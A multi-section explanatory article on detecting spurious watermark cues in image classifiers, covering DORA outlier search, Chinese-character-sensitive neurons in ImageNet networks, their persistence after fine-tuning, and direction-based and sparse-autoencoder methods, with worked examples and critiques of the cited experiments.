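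A short distance between two very different classes can be a warning that the classifier relies on an unintended cue. For ResNet18, "zebra" and "lionfish" are close, and the photographs that strongly activate both logits suggest this is because both animals have bold stripes. "Broom" and "safe" are also close, but the photographs that strongly activate both of their logits share watermarks.

### Picking out the outliers

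After DORA computed the distance between every pair of neurons, Bykov and colleagues identified unusual neurons using the *local outlier factor* (LOF), a general method for finding isolated points. LOF compares the density of points around a neuron with the density around its neighbours.

In simplified form, the density around a neuron is 1 divided by the average distance to its nearest neighbours. If a neuron is 0.4 away from its neighbours on average, its density is 2.5. If those neighbours are 0.1 away from their own neighbours, their density is 10. The neuron's score is its neighbours' density divided by its own, which is 10 divided by 2.5, or 4. A neuron in the middle of an evenly spaced group scores about 1.

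The comparison is local because some groups of neurons are more spread out than others. A distance of 0.4 would be unremarkable among neurons that are all about 0.4 apart. Bykov and colleagues used 20 neighbours per neuron and usually treated the 1% of neurons with the highest scores as outliers. They chose that percentage themselves, so LOF returns outliers even for a layer with nothing wrong in it.

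### Two tests with known answers

To find out whether the distance reflects meaning, Bykov and colleagues compared it with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. One WordNet measure of the distance between two words is

1 − 2 × (depth of their closest shared ancestor) / (sum of their own depths)

If two dog breeds are at depth 10 and their shared ancestor "dog" is at depth 9, their distance is 1 − 18/20 = 0.1. If a dog at depth 10 and a ship at depth 8 share only a very general ancestor at depth 2, their distance is 1 − 4/18, or about 0.78.

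The researchers computed the extreme-activation distance between the class logits of eight ImageNet networks and measured its correlation with three WordNet distances and one based on how words occur in text. The layer-wise version's average correlation was 0.50 using photographs and 0.40 using generated pictures. Three standard measures, which compare two logits over a whole collection of photographs, reached 0.40 to 0.43. The version using generated pictures, which needs no photographs, did about as well as the standard measures but was less consistent, with correlations from 0.16 for one network to 0.53 for another.

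A perfect correlation isn't the goal, because lionfish and zebras both have stripes, though they are far apart in WordNet's tree, and a network with a watermark shortcut should show a short distance between "broom" and "safe".

The other test is closer to the intended use. Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and 10 classes of handwritten digits. They then checked whether outlier detection could pick out the ten digit logits from the distances alone. The table gives the AUC for LOF and the average AUC over LOF and four other detection methods.

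| Distance | AUC with LOF | Average AUC, five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Standard correlation, photographs | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Extreme-activation, photographs, pairwise | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Extreme-activation, photographs, layer-wise | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Extreme-activation, generated, pairwise | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Extreme-activation, generated, layer-wise | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The data-free pairwise distance separated the digits perfectly when combined with LOF, but the researchers searched ResNet18 with the layer-wise distance, which had an AUC of 0.87. The results also depend heavily on the detection method. With one of the other four methods, the standard correlation had an AUC of 1.00, so the extreme-activation distance is not always better.

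This test is easy because white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs. A watermark, however, lies on top of an ordinary photograph, and a neuron that detects it may also respond to fences, printed fabric or book covers. Both tests also use logits, whose classes are known. Neurons inside the network have no known labels, so the researchers had to check each finding separately.

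### The neurons that respond to text

Bykov and colleagues first searched the last feature layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The layer has 512 neurons, and they generated five pictures for each. LOF picked out six neurons (7, 99, 154, 160, 162 and 393), although the paper gives the number as five. The pictures for neuron 154 contained patterns that looked like Chinese characters.

To check this impression, they took 998 ImageNet photographs and made a copy of each with seven Chinese characters added in a random place. They drew the characters at random from the 20 most common, so a neuron could not score well just by recognising one word.

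Neuron 154 had an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Six neurons close to it (81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489) were also sensitive to the characters. The researchers searched a million training photographs for those that excited these neurons most, and some of those photographs had Chinese watermarks.

They found similar neurons in two other networks. In MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, they searched 1,280 channels, and LOF returned 13 outliers. According to the paper's text, four of these (397, 484, 806 and 1131) detect Chinese characters, though the number in a caption is three. Neighbouring channels were also sensitive to the characters, and together they form a visible cluster on a map of the layer.

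The researchers searched a layer of DenseNet121 that has 1,024 channels. One of the ten outliers, neuron 768, responded to Chinese characters. Neuron 427, which responds to Latin letters, appeared only when they raised the share of outliers from 1% to 3.5%, or 35 neurons. Its AUC was 0.84 on photographs with random Latin letters, and three of its neighbours also responded to such text. Neurons 768 and 427 both stayed sensitive to text when the researchers fine-tuned the network on chest X-rays.

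### Unusual neurons and unwanted neurons

Bykov and colleagues write that outliers often correspond to unwanted concepts. Their own counts are more modest:

| Network | Neurons searched | Outliers | Identified as watermark detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| CLIP (ResNet50 version) | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

That is 6 of 35 outliers. Some of the remaining 29 may respond to other unwanted cues, but the paper doesn't establish this for most of them. In CLIP, where the researchers set the share of outliers to 0.25%, the strongest outlier responded to white images and white backgrounds. This could become a shortcut, for example if a shop photographs only some of its products on white. The other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. An outlier search will inevitably find such neurons too, because a network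 might have only one neuron for something like coral reefs, and that neuron wouldn't need repair.

DORA is still much better than picking neurons at random. In ResNet18, the cluster around neuron 154 has seven members, so six randomly chosen neurons would include one of them only about 8% of the time. Examining six neurons instead of 512 also saves a lot of work. An auditor can treat the outliers as a short list of neurons to examine, most of which will probably turn out to be harmless.

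Missed detectors are a bigger concern. Six of the seven neurons in the ResNet18 cluster were not outliers, and the researchers found them only by looking at the neighbours of the seventh. If the seventh had scored slightly lower, the search would have missed the whole cluster.

The risk grows as more neurons detect the same cue. In a cluster of seven neurons, each has only six others near it, so at least 14 of its 20 nearest neighbours lie outside the cluster. In a cluster of 30, all 20 could be watermark detectors too, and LOF would treat each neuron as an ordinary member of a dense group. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that DORA may fail when unwanted behaviour is widespread in a layer. This limitation matters because a cue that many neurons detect may well affect many decisions.

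In CLIP, they found one unwanted group by drawing a map of the layer and inspecting its clusters by hand, without using LOF. Five neurons in that group responded to pornographic content. Such a map can reveal large groups that an outlier search misses, but only if a person looks at the right cluster and recognises what its neurons have in common.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things causes a different problem. If three of its five pictures show cats and two show text, the distance uses the average response to all five, so the neuron may look moderately similar to both groups. A search of single neurons can also miss a concept that the network spreads over many of them. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's 2021 article on CLIP, reports that the model often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, though the researchers could not find a "San Francisco" neuron. *SALVE* (2025)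 applies activation maximisation to features learned from a layer's activations instead of to single neurons.

### What the watermark neurons do to the answer

The AUC of 0.94 shows that ResNet18 encodes Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues call neuron 154 and its neighbours "Clever-Hans representations", a term that suggests the network also relies on the characters. But some ImageNet classes, such as "menu" and "book jacket", normally include text, so a neuron like 427 could help recognise them.

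The paper has some evidence that the watermark neurons influence the output. When the researchers ran the pictures they had generated for these neurons through the whole of ResNet18, the most frequent predictions were "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". They also generated pictures for the logits of several of these classes, and those pictures contained patterns like Chinese characters as well.

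This fits the earlier finding that pasted Chinese characters make many networks classify images as "carton". But a picture generated for neuron 154 also activates other neurons, and any of them could have caused that classification. The picture also activates the neuron as strongly as the program can manage, while a half-transparent watermark on a photograph may raise its activation only a little. And the picture contains no object that could lead the network to a different classification. So a watermark neuron might determine how the network classifies such a picture without affecting how it classifies a photograph of a teapot.

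The researchers had 998 photographs with and without characters, so they could have tested this by counting how often the characters changed the network's prediction. They could also have held neuron 154 at its value for the plain photograph while running the network on the watermarked copy. If the prediction then changed back, the watermark would have been affecting it through that neuron. The paper reports neither test.

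The weights are another source of evidence. Neuron 154 is in the last feature layer, so comparing its weight for "carton" with its weights for other classes would show which class scores it raises most, although the size of the effect also depends on how much a watermark changes the activation. *WASP* (2024) also starts from the class weights. It compares them with word representations in models such as CLIP, and looks for classes whose weights have drifted during training towards something outside the meaning of the class.

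### Generated pictures and real photographs

DORA assumes that a neuron's generated pictures can stand in for the photographs that would activate it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They generated pictures for the class logits of Inception-V1, an older convolutional network, using the same general method as Bykov and colleagues. They then compared how these pictures and real photographs of the same class activated each layer. If the picture generated for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, both should activate many of the same neurons in the layers before the output.

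The researchers measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.6, and a cat and an aeroplane had a correlation of 0.2. A generated cat with a correlation of 0.3 to real cats would then score (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

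The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. There, the generated picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. The similarity increased in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

DORA works mainly with late layers, where the similarity was higher. This is only partly reassuring because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two pictures can produce similar activations in a late layer after activating quite different neurons earlier. The ResNet18 comparison between distances computed from photographs and those computed from generated pictures is better evidence for DORA, since it tests the quantity that the method uses. But it covers only the logits of one network, not the inner layers where the researchers found the watermark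 neurons.

More generally, activation maximisation looks for the picture at which a neuron's response peaks, and two neurons can peak at the same picture but respond differently to everything else. The resulting visualisations can therefore mislead people about how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with other methods.

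Bykov and colleagues largely worked this way when they identified the watermark neurons. They suspected from the generated pictures that neuron 154 detects Chinese characters, and confirmed it using photographs with pasted characters. An error in the generated pictures could have made them overlook other neurons, but it cannot explain the AUC of 0.94.

The list of affected classes has weaker support, because it comes entirely from generated pictures. The experiments with watermarks pasted onto photographs provide separate evidence for "carton". Showing that a watermark also changes the answer for "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom" would require the same kind of experiment.

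## Watermark detectors in twenty pre-trained networks and after fine-tuning

With DORA, Bykov and colleagues found neurons that detect watermarks in three networks trained on ImageNet. Engineers often download such *pre-trained* networks and adapt them to other tasks, such as reading X-rays, so a watermark detector can end up in a program whose makers have never seen the watermarked training images. In *Mark My Words*, three members of the same team, Kirill Bykov, Klaus-Robert Müller and Marina Höhne, later looked for such detectors in twenty popular networks. Nearly all of the networks had class scores that responded strongly to Chinese characters. It is much less clear how often this changes a decision, especially after fine-tuning.

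### Four scripts and twenty networks

As in the DORA study, the researchers added random strings of seven symbols to 998 ImageNet photographs. This time they made four copies of each photograph, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits.

The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to two vision transformers. For every class logit and every channel in the last feature layer, the researchers calculated the AUC for telling watermarked photographs from plain ones. They then converted each AUC, here called A, into a single measure of sensitivity:

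d = max(A, 1 − A)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.9 and a neuron with an AUC of 0.1 both have a d of 0.9, because a neuron that is less active on watermarked images can detect watermarks just as well as one that is more active. A watermark can also raise a class score by lowering a neuron's activation, if the neuron's weight for that class is negative. Suppose a watermark lowers a neuron's activation from 0.9 to 0.1, and the neuron's weight for the class "broom" is −2. The neuron's contribution to the "broom" logit goes from −1.8 to −0.2, so the watermark raises the logit by 1.6.

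This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In the DORA study, the highest AUC in ResNet18's last feature layer was 0.94, yet *Mark My Words* lists ResNet18 among the networks with several features above a d of 0.95. Those features could be neurons that watermarks switch off, though a new set of random watermarks may also have shifted the scores slightly.

### Brooms, safes and web sites

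Besides "carton", the affected classes include "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The DORA study had already found these classes, but only in ResNet18. The new survey found the effect in many networks by comparing the same photographs with and without a watermark. In GoogLeNet, another older convolutional network, up to 285 of the 1,000 class logits were sensitive to Chinese characters.

The other three scripts had a weaker effect, and the classes that responded most to them were those for which writing is legitimate evidence, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Brooms don't normally have writing on them, so Chinese characters shouldn't raise a network's "broom" score. The researchers therefore treat only the response to Chinese characters as Clever Hans behaviour.

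This distinction is sensible, but some cases are unclear. A monitor often displays text, so part of that class's response may be legitimate. A legitimate cue can also cause mistakes, for example if a Latin watermark makes the network classify a photograph of a teapot as "web site". Chinese characters are wider and denser than Latin letters at the same font size, so the Chinese watermarks covered more of each picture. This may explain some of the difference in results between the scripts.

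For some classes, the average AUC for Chinese characters was far below 0.5. The researchers describe these classes as detecting the *absence* of watermarks. The low AUCs may instead be a side effect of the usual training procedure, which pushes some logits up and others down by amounts that add up to zero. If a watermark raises hundreds of logits, it will probably lower others, even if the network never learned to treat a missing watermark as evidence for those classes.

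Each pair of photographs differs only in the watermark, so the survey shows that watermarks change the class scores, but not how often they change the predicted class. Suppose the "broom" logit lies between −3 and −1 on plain photographs and between 0 and 2 on watermarked ones. Its AUC is 1, but if the correct class always has a logit of 12, the network never predicts "broom". Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used a stricter test for other ImageNet cues. They showed that a harmful cue alone can trigger the prediction of a class, and released a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier relies on such cues.

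### Newer surveys of pre-trained networks

More recent work has separately measured what networks encode and how it affects their answers. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that pre-trained networks register details people can hardly see, such as traces of the camera type or JPEG compression settings. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, then investigated where this sensitivity comes from.

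To measure how well a network's features encode the JPEG setting, they trained a linear probe to predict the setting from those features. To measure its effect on classification, they classified each test picture by finding the labelled pictures with the most similar features. In one run, the test picture had the same JPEG setting as the labelled pictures of its own class, and in the other, the same setting as those of all the other classes. If JPEG traces had no effect, accuracy would be the same in both runs.

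Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, encoded more of these traces than networks trained on the standard version, and the traces interfered more with their predictions. JPEG settings also correlate more strongly with class in the larger collection (0.067 versus 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). Both correlations are tiny and the two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone proves little.

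More convincing evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Stojnić's team gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting, applied it to a chosen share of the class's training pictures and gave the rest random settings. The larger the share, the better a probe could read the setting and the more the setting interfered with the network's predictions. When all the settings were random, the probe did little better than guessing. A network apparently learns to encode such a trace mainly when it helps to predict the class. Watermark detectors may develop for the same reason, though the experiment didn't include watermarks.

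The training method also affects how sensitive a network is to JPEG and camera traces. Blurring the training pictures, changing their colours and turning some of them grey greatly reduced both sensitivities. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels but with the same three alterations, is among the least sensitive networks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, which depended less on areas outside the labelled object than two transformers trained in other ways.

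### What survives fine-tuning

Engineers commonly adapt a pre-trained network either by freezing its features and training only a new last layer, or by letting all the weights change. Watermark detectors remain after the first procedure because their weights don't change. Bykov and colleagues tested whether they also remain after the second.

DORA had found that neuron 427 in DenseNet121 detects Latin text and neuron 768 detects Chinese characters. The whole network was then fine-tuned on CheXpert, a training set of 224,316 chest X-rays, until it reached an AUC of about 0.88 on the new task. Neuron 427's AUC for Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and neuron 768 also remained a good detector of Chinese characters.

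One reason for this may be that training mostly changes what the new pictures exercise. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. For a picture x with label y (0 or 1) and weights w, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

where σ converts the score w·x into a probability. If some input is 0 in every new picture, the change to its weight is also 0.

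Suppose a network has two inputs, one describing the object and the other a watermark, and their weights after pre-training are 1 and 2. A new picture without a watermark is x = (1, 0) and has the label 0. Its score is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so a training step of size 1 lowers the first weight to 0.27. The second weight stays at 2 because its input is 0. A watermark will therefore still add 2 to the score, however long training continues on such pictures.

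In a deep network this holds only roughly, because the same weights help detect many different patterns. It fits neuron 768 well, since American chest X-rays presumably contain few Chinese characters. Neuron 427 is less clear. X-rays often have letters printed on them, so fine-tuning may have preserved this neuron because it was useful.

Salman's team also tested whether inherited cues change a network's predictions. They pasted a yellow disc, which is a cue for the ImageNet class "tennis ball", onto test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has no such class. In a second test they used a pattern like a chain-link fence. Both cues shifted the predictions of networks pre-trained on ImageNet, even when fine-tuning could change all the weights, but not the predictions of networks trained only on CIFAR-10. So a fine-tuned network can inherit reliance on a cue as well as a neuron that detects it.

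The choice of fine-tuning data can weaken biases inherited from pre-training. In another experiment, the team added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, and the networks still responded to it after fine-tuning on other datasets. Adding the square at random to the fine-tuning pictures corrected this when all the weights could change, but not completely when the features were frozen. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, likewise found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct inherited biases, often with little loss of accuracy.

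For medical images, the pre-training data also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. *Source Matters* (2024) compares networks pre-trained on ImageNet with those pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. After fine-tuning on X-rays and CT scans, the two groups did about equally well on ordinary tests, but the ImageNet group generally relied more on artificial shortcuts. The exception was noise added to X-rays, which both groups relied on heavily.

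### Whether a watermark changes a diagnosis

The CheXpert test doesn't show that neuron 427 affects any diagnosis. The researchers measured the neuron's AUC after fine-tuning with watermarked ImageNet photographs, not X-rays. Fine-tuning for a new task also requires new class weights, and those could be close to 0 for this neuron. A direct test would be to add text to X-rays, or remove it, and count how many diagnoses change.

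Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, came closer to such a test. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that determines how much information to take from each patch of the picture. In a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, they found that one of the 144 heads often concentrated on text in the top left corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. When they replaced the corner with realistic surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in those 123 X-rays and stayed about the same in the others.

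They then fine-tuned all the layers, and the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 X-rays. But they used only 200 pictures, about a thousandth of the number in CheXpert, so the lack of change is not surprising.

Switching off the head in a transformer fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays changed the diagnosis for 4.9% of the X-rays in which the head favoured the corner and for 5.2% of the others. If the head passed corner text on to the diagnosis, switching it off should have changed more diagnoses in the first group. Switching off two more heads along with it changed 9.8% of the diagnoses in the first group and 11.7% in the second.

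Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in many places, so that removing a few heads has no specific effect. Their second result does not rule out the alternative that the signal is too weak to matter, although they say it does. They chose the two extra heads because their attention was concentrated on few patches, not because they had shown that these heads respond to text. The results fit equally well with a network that encodes the text but makes little use of it. They already had all 200 X-rays with the corner text removed, and comparing the diagnoses for the two versions would have helped to settle the matter, but they report only how the attention changed.

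### Leaving out the most sensitive features

Engineers who freeze a network's features can avoid the problem fairly easily by leaving the watermark detectors out of the new last layer's inputs. *Mark My Words* tests this with DenseNet161 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. The researchers ranked the network's roughly 2,200 features by their sensitivity to Chinese characters. They then left out between 0.5% and 50% of the features, starting with the most sensitive, and trained a new last layer each time.

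Leaving out 0.5% of the features, or about 11, made the new class logits respond much less strongly to Chinese characters. Leaving out as many as 10%, or about 220, had no significant effect on accuracy.

The new classes responded to Chinese characters even though Caltech-256 has its own pictures and labels. One possible reason is that a watermark detector also responds weakly to fences or printed fabric, and a class whose pictures often show such things will give it a positive weight. A real watermark then activates the neuron much more strongly than any fence did. If a neuron is inactive on all the new pictures, its new weights stay near their random starting values, for the reason Salman's team describe, and a watermark will raise or lower the class scores arbitrarily.

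The experiment measured how the logits responded, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the method would prevent. It also had no control in which the researchers removed the same number of features at random. Removing 11 random features out of 2,200 would hardly have mattered, so the first result is probably due to which features were chosen, but a control would be useful for the tests that removed more features.

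The method also targets only the cue used for the ranking. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, suppressing one shortcut often strengthened another. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a network to ignore JPEG settings, however, it also became less sensitive to other invisible traces. An engineer who leaves out the detectors of Chinese characters would therefore have to test the new network for Latin text and other likely cues as well.

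## Watermarks encoded as directions rather than single neurons

The surveys of pre-trained networks tested neurons one at a time, so they can miss a watermark that changes many neurons slightly. Researchers therefore also look for *directions* in a layer's activation space, which are weighted sums of several neurons' activations. In one experiment, a method that used no labels recovered a watermark planted on pictures of chess rooks, and subtracting the watermark's direction undid about half of the damage to the network's accuracy. In larger networks, researchers have found many interpretable directions but less evidence that the networks' answers depend on them.

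### A watermark that no single neuron reveals

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to grass and the second to sky. All the pictures are landscapes, so more grass means less sky, and the two responses to the scenery always add up to 8. A watermark adds 1 to each neuron's response.

| Picture | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, mostly sky | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Plain, mostly grass | 7 | 1 | 8 |
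| Watermarked, slightly more grass | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Watermarked, slightly more sky | 4 | 6 | 10 |

On these four pictures, each neuron alone has an AUC of 0.5 for the watermark, no better than guessing, while the sum of the neurons has an AUC of 1. Using every landscape both with and without the watermark would raise each neuron's AUC only to about 0.63.

Both neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a common explanation called *superposition*, in which a network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction instead of a neuron. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other, but they allow many directions that partly overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties occur in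 the same picture.

Real neurons respond to a mix of concepts to varying degrees. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) labelled each neuron with the concept it detected best, using photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. In a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, an average of 69% of the image patches a neuron picked out showed the labelled concept. For directions learned with their method, the figure was about 82%. The gap was wider in EfficientNet, another convolutional network (56% against about 74%), and small in VGG16 (58% against about 61%).

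A concept activation vector is also a direction, but computing one requires images already labeled by whether they contain the watermark. The method of Doumanoglou and colleagues doesn't need these labels.

### Detecting a concept and adding it

The method learns two directions for each concept. The *detecting direction* gives the weights for measuring how strongly a concept is present. The *signal direction* is the way the activations move when the concept becomes stronger. As the suppressor variables showed, these can differ because other properties also affect the same neurons. In a simple model with one concept, a patch's activations are

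x = αs + βd

Here s is the signal direction, α is the strength of the concept, and βd is everything unrelated to it.

Say a watermark excites only the first of two neurons, so s = (1, 0), while grass excites both equally, so d = (1, 1). A patch with watermark strength α = 2 and grass strength β = 3 then has activations 2s + 3d = (5, 3). The detecting direction w = (1, −1) cancels the grass and recovers the watermark's strength, 5 − 3 = 2. But a stronger watermark moves the activations along s, not along w.

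To find the detecting directions, the program trains many detectors at once on patches from unlabelled pictures. Each detector computes w·x − b and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes these values towards 0 or 1. It also pushes each patch to activate only a few detectors, because a small piece of a picture usually shows only a few things. Detectors that respond to almost nothing or to too much are penalised.

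The program then estimates each signal direction from the patches that activate the detector. For each neuron, it divides the covariance between the neuron's activation and the detector's reading by the variance of the readings. For example, suppose three watermarked patches have the activations (2, 1), (6, 4) and (4, 1). With w = (1, −1), the readings are 1, 2 and 3. The ratio is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, which recovers the signal direction (1, 0).

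Including patches without the concept would distort the estimate of its direction. A patch that shows a car doesn't usually show a tree, so across all patches, a stronger "car" reading goes with a weaker "tree" reading, and the estimated car direction would pick up part of the tree direction. On artificial data with known directions, estimates from only the patches with the concept matched almost perfectly, while estimates from all patches were less reliable.

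None of this ensures that the network uses the directions, so training also includes a step that runs part of the network. The program shifts a picture's activations to a point where every detector's output is inconclusive and runs the remaining layers from there. It then adjusts the directions to make the class probabilities as even as possible. This assumes that a network without clear information about any concept should produce no clear answer. Training also uses a rule that keeps each detecting direction at right angles to the other concepts' signal directions. With both the step and the rule, the number of directions in EfficientNet that significantly influenced at least one class rose from 93 to 673, out of 1,120.

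### The word "rook" on pictures of chess pieces

To try the method on a known shortcut, Doumanoglou and colleagues took 210 small pictures of bishops, knights and rooks from online chess. They set aside 30% for testing and wrote the word "rook" in the top left corner of half the rook pictures in the training set. They then trained a small convolutional network with 16 channels in its last layer of filters.

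The network classified 93% of the clean test pictures correctly. When the researchers added the word to all of them, the network labeled every picture "rook" and its accuracy fell to 34%, roughly the share of rooks. This intervention had already established that the network relied on the word. The researchers still had to test whether the method could find the word among the activations.

With six detectors, the method found the watermark. One detector marked it with an overlap of 0.85 between the marked area and the true one (the area they share divided by the total area they cover together). The researchers also used labels to compute the signal direction, as the difference between the average activations with and without the word. The cosine between this direction and the one learned without labels was 0.99, where 1 means that they are the same. Moving the activations along the learned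 direction consistently raised the probability of "rook" and lowered the probabilities of the other two classes.

They then subtracted the signal direction wherever the detector found the watermark, without retraining the network. They subtracted just enough to lower the detector's reading to its average for patches without the watermark. The table gives the share of watermarked test pictures the network classified correctly.

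| Piece | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bishops | 0% | 50% |
| Knights | 0% | 72% |
| Rooks | 100% | 73% |
| All | 34% | 65% |

Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, at 92%. After the repair, the network still classified 30% of the watermarked bishops as rooks. The test set has only about 63 pictures, so the 31-point gain amounts to about 20 pictures.

As a control, the researchers replaced the signal direction with a random one in ten trials. Nine had no effect on accuracy and one raised it by 15 points, so disturbing the activations is not usually enough to raise it. Subtracting the *detecting* direction didn't help either. In the grass example, subtracting along (1, −1) would raise the second neuron's activation, which the watermark never affected.

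The task was easy in that the network was tiny, the watermark always appeared in the same corner, and the researchers had only six detectors to search and knew what they were looking for. Someone auditing a large network may have to search a thousand directions without knowing whether any of them represents a watermark.

### Sparse autoencoders

A more common way to find directions without labels is a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large, learned set. It has two parts:

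z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder, W₁, turns the activations x into a longer list z, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. Each number in z is a *feature*. The decoder, W₂, has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the results to reconstruct the activations as x̂. Each feature therefore has two directions, one in the encoder for detecting it and one in the decoder for adding it to the reconstruction.

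Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x plus a penalty on the size of the features. The penalty makes most features zero for any one patch. A variant called TopK instead keeps only the k largest features and sets the rest to zero.

The limit on how many features can be active at once determines how the autoencoder decomposes an activation. Suppose the decoder has the directions (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for wheels and (1, 1) for a watermark. The activations (3, 3) could mean 3 times fur plus 3 times wheels, or 3 times the watermark. If only one feature can be active, only the watermark gives an exact reconstruction. A patch that shows fur and wheels and produces the same activations would also be decomposed as a watermark, so the method relies on such coincidences being rare.

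To name a feature, researchers run many pictures through the network, collect the patches with the highest values for that feature, and look for what they have in common. Sharma did this for a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, fine-tuned to sort aircraft photographs into 70 families such as "Boeing 737". It classified 92.2% of the test pictures correctly. Its last feature stage has 768 numbers at each of 49 positions, and the autoencoder rewrote these as 8,192 features while preserving 99.8% of their variance.

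Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each of 100 features. One feature responded mainly to the windows of airliners, and another to the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight features studied closely responded to only one thing. A feature for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches showed Boeing 737s, so "landing gear" may describe only part of what it detects.

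Changing the autoencoder's settings does not simply remove this mixing. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) varied the settings of a related method in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* and found that allowing more features improved the reconstruction but made individual features less pure. A mixed feature can still give an auditor a cue to test, as long as the test changes that cue in the picture without changing the others.

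### Features that people can read and features that matter

Sharma tested the eight features in two ways. One test blurred the part of the picture where the feature was strongest, either one patch or a block of up to three by three patches. The other set the feature to zero inside the network and compared the result with a run that used the autoencoder's unchanged reconstruction, which separates the feature's effect from the autoencoder's errors.

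| Change | Average drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Blur the block around the feature's patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random block | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at all positions | 0.10 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at all positions | 0.00 | 0% |

The blurring results show that these regions contain useful evidence, but not that the features represent it. Blurring a block removes everything in it, and a random block used for comparison may contain mostly sky. Suppressing a single feature is a more specific test. It had some effect, whereas suppressing random features did almost nothing, but it never changed a prediction.

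Sharma suggests that the evidence for an aircraft type is distributed over several features, so suppressing just one may make the property it represents seem less important than it is. Suppressing groups of related features would test this. Until that is done, the eight features show what the classifier encodes but are only weak evidence of what it relies on.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also found that directions that are easier to interpret often have less influence. They measured how consistently moving the activations along a direction raised or lowered each class's probability. In the ResNet18 with 512 directions, those from principal component analysis had an average influence of 0.74, although only 25% of the patches they picked out showed the labelled concept. That share was much larger for the learned directions, but their influence was 0.61 to 0.63. The researchers suggest that a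 direction with a low share mixes several concepts, so it affects many classes.

This trade-off doesn't hold in every network. In EfficientNet the difference was only about 0.01, and in VGG16 the learned directions had more influence than the others. The measure also ignores the size of an effect, so a direction that always changes a probability by a tiny amount gets the highest score. A direction can have low average influence even if the network relies on it strongly for one class, which is the pattern a watermark shortcut would usually produce.

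### Recovering concepts that people had already labelled

Another way to test a search without labels is to check whether it finds concepts people have already identified. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, using DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without class labels. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on its activations for ImageNet pictures, then used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, to find the single feature that best detected each kind of object.

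The table compares the autoencoders with three older methods: principal component analysis; k-means, which sorts patches into clusters; and SemiNMF, which builds activations from non-negative amounts of learned directions. The last column gives the share of object classes for which at least one feature had an average precision of 0.3 or higher.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes reaching 0.3 |
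|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.03 | 3% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.09 | 8% |
| SemiNMF | 0.09 | 8% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.22 | 26% |
| TopK and Matryoshka autoencoder | 0.39 | 58% |

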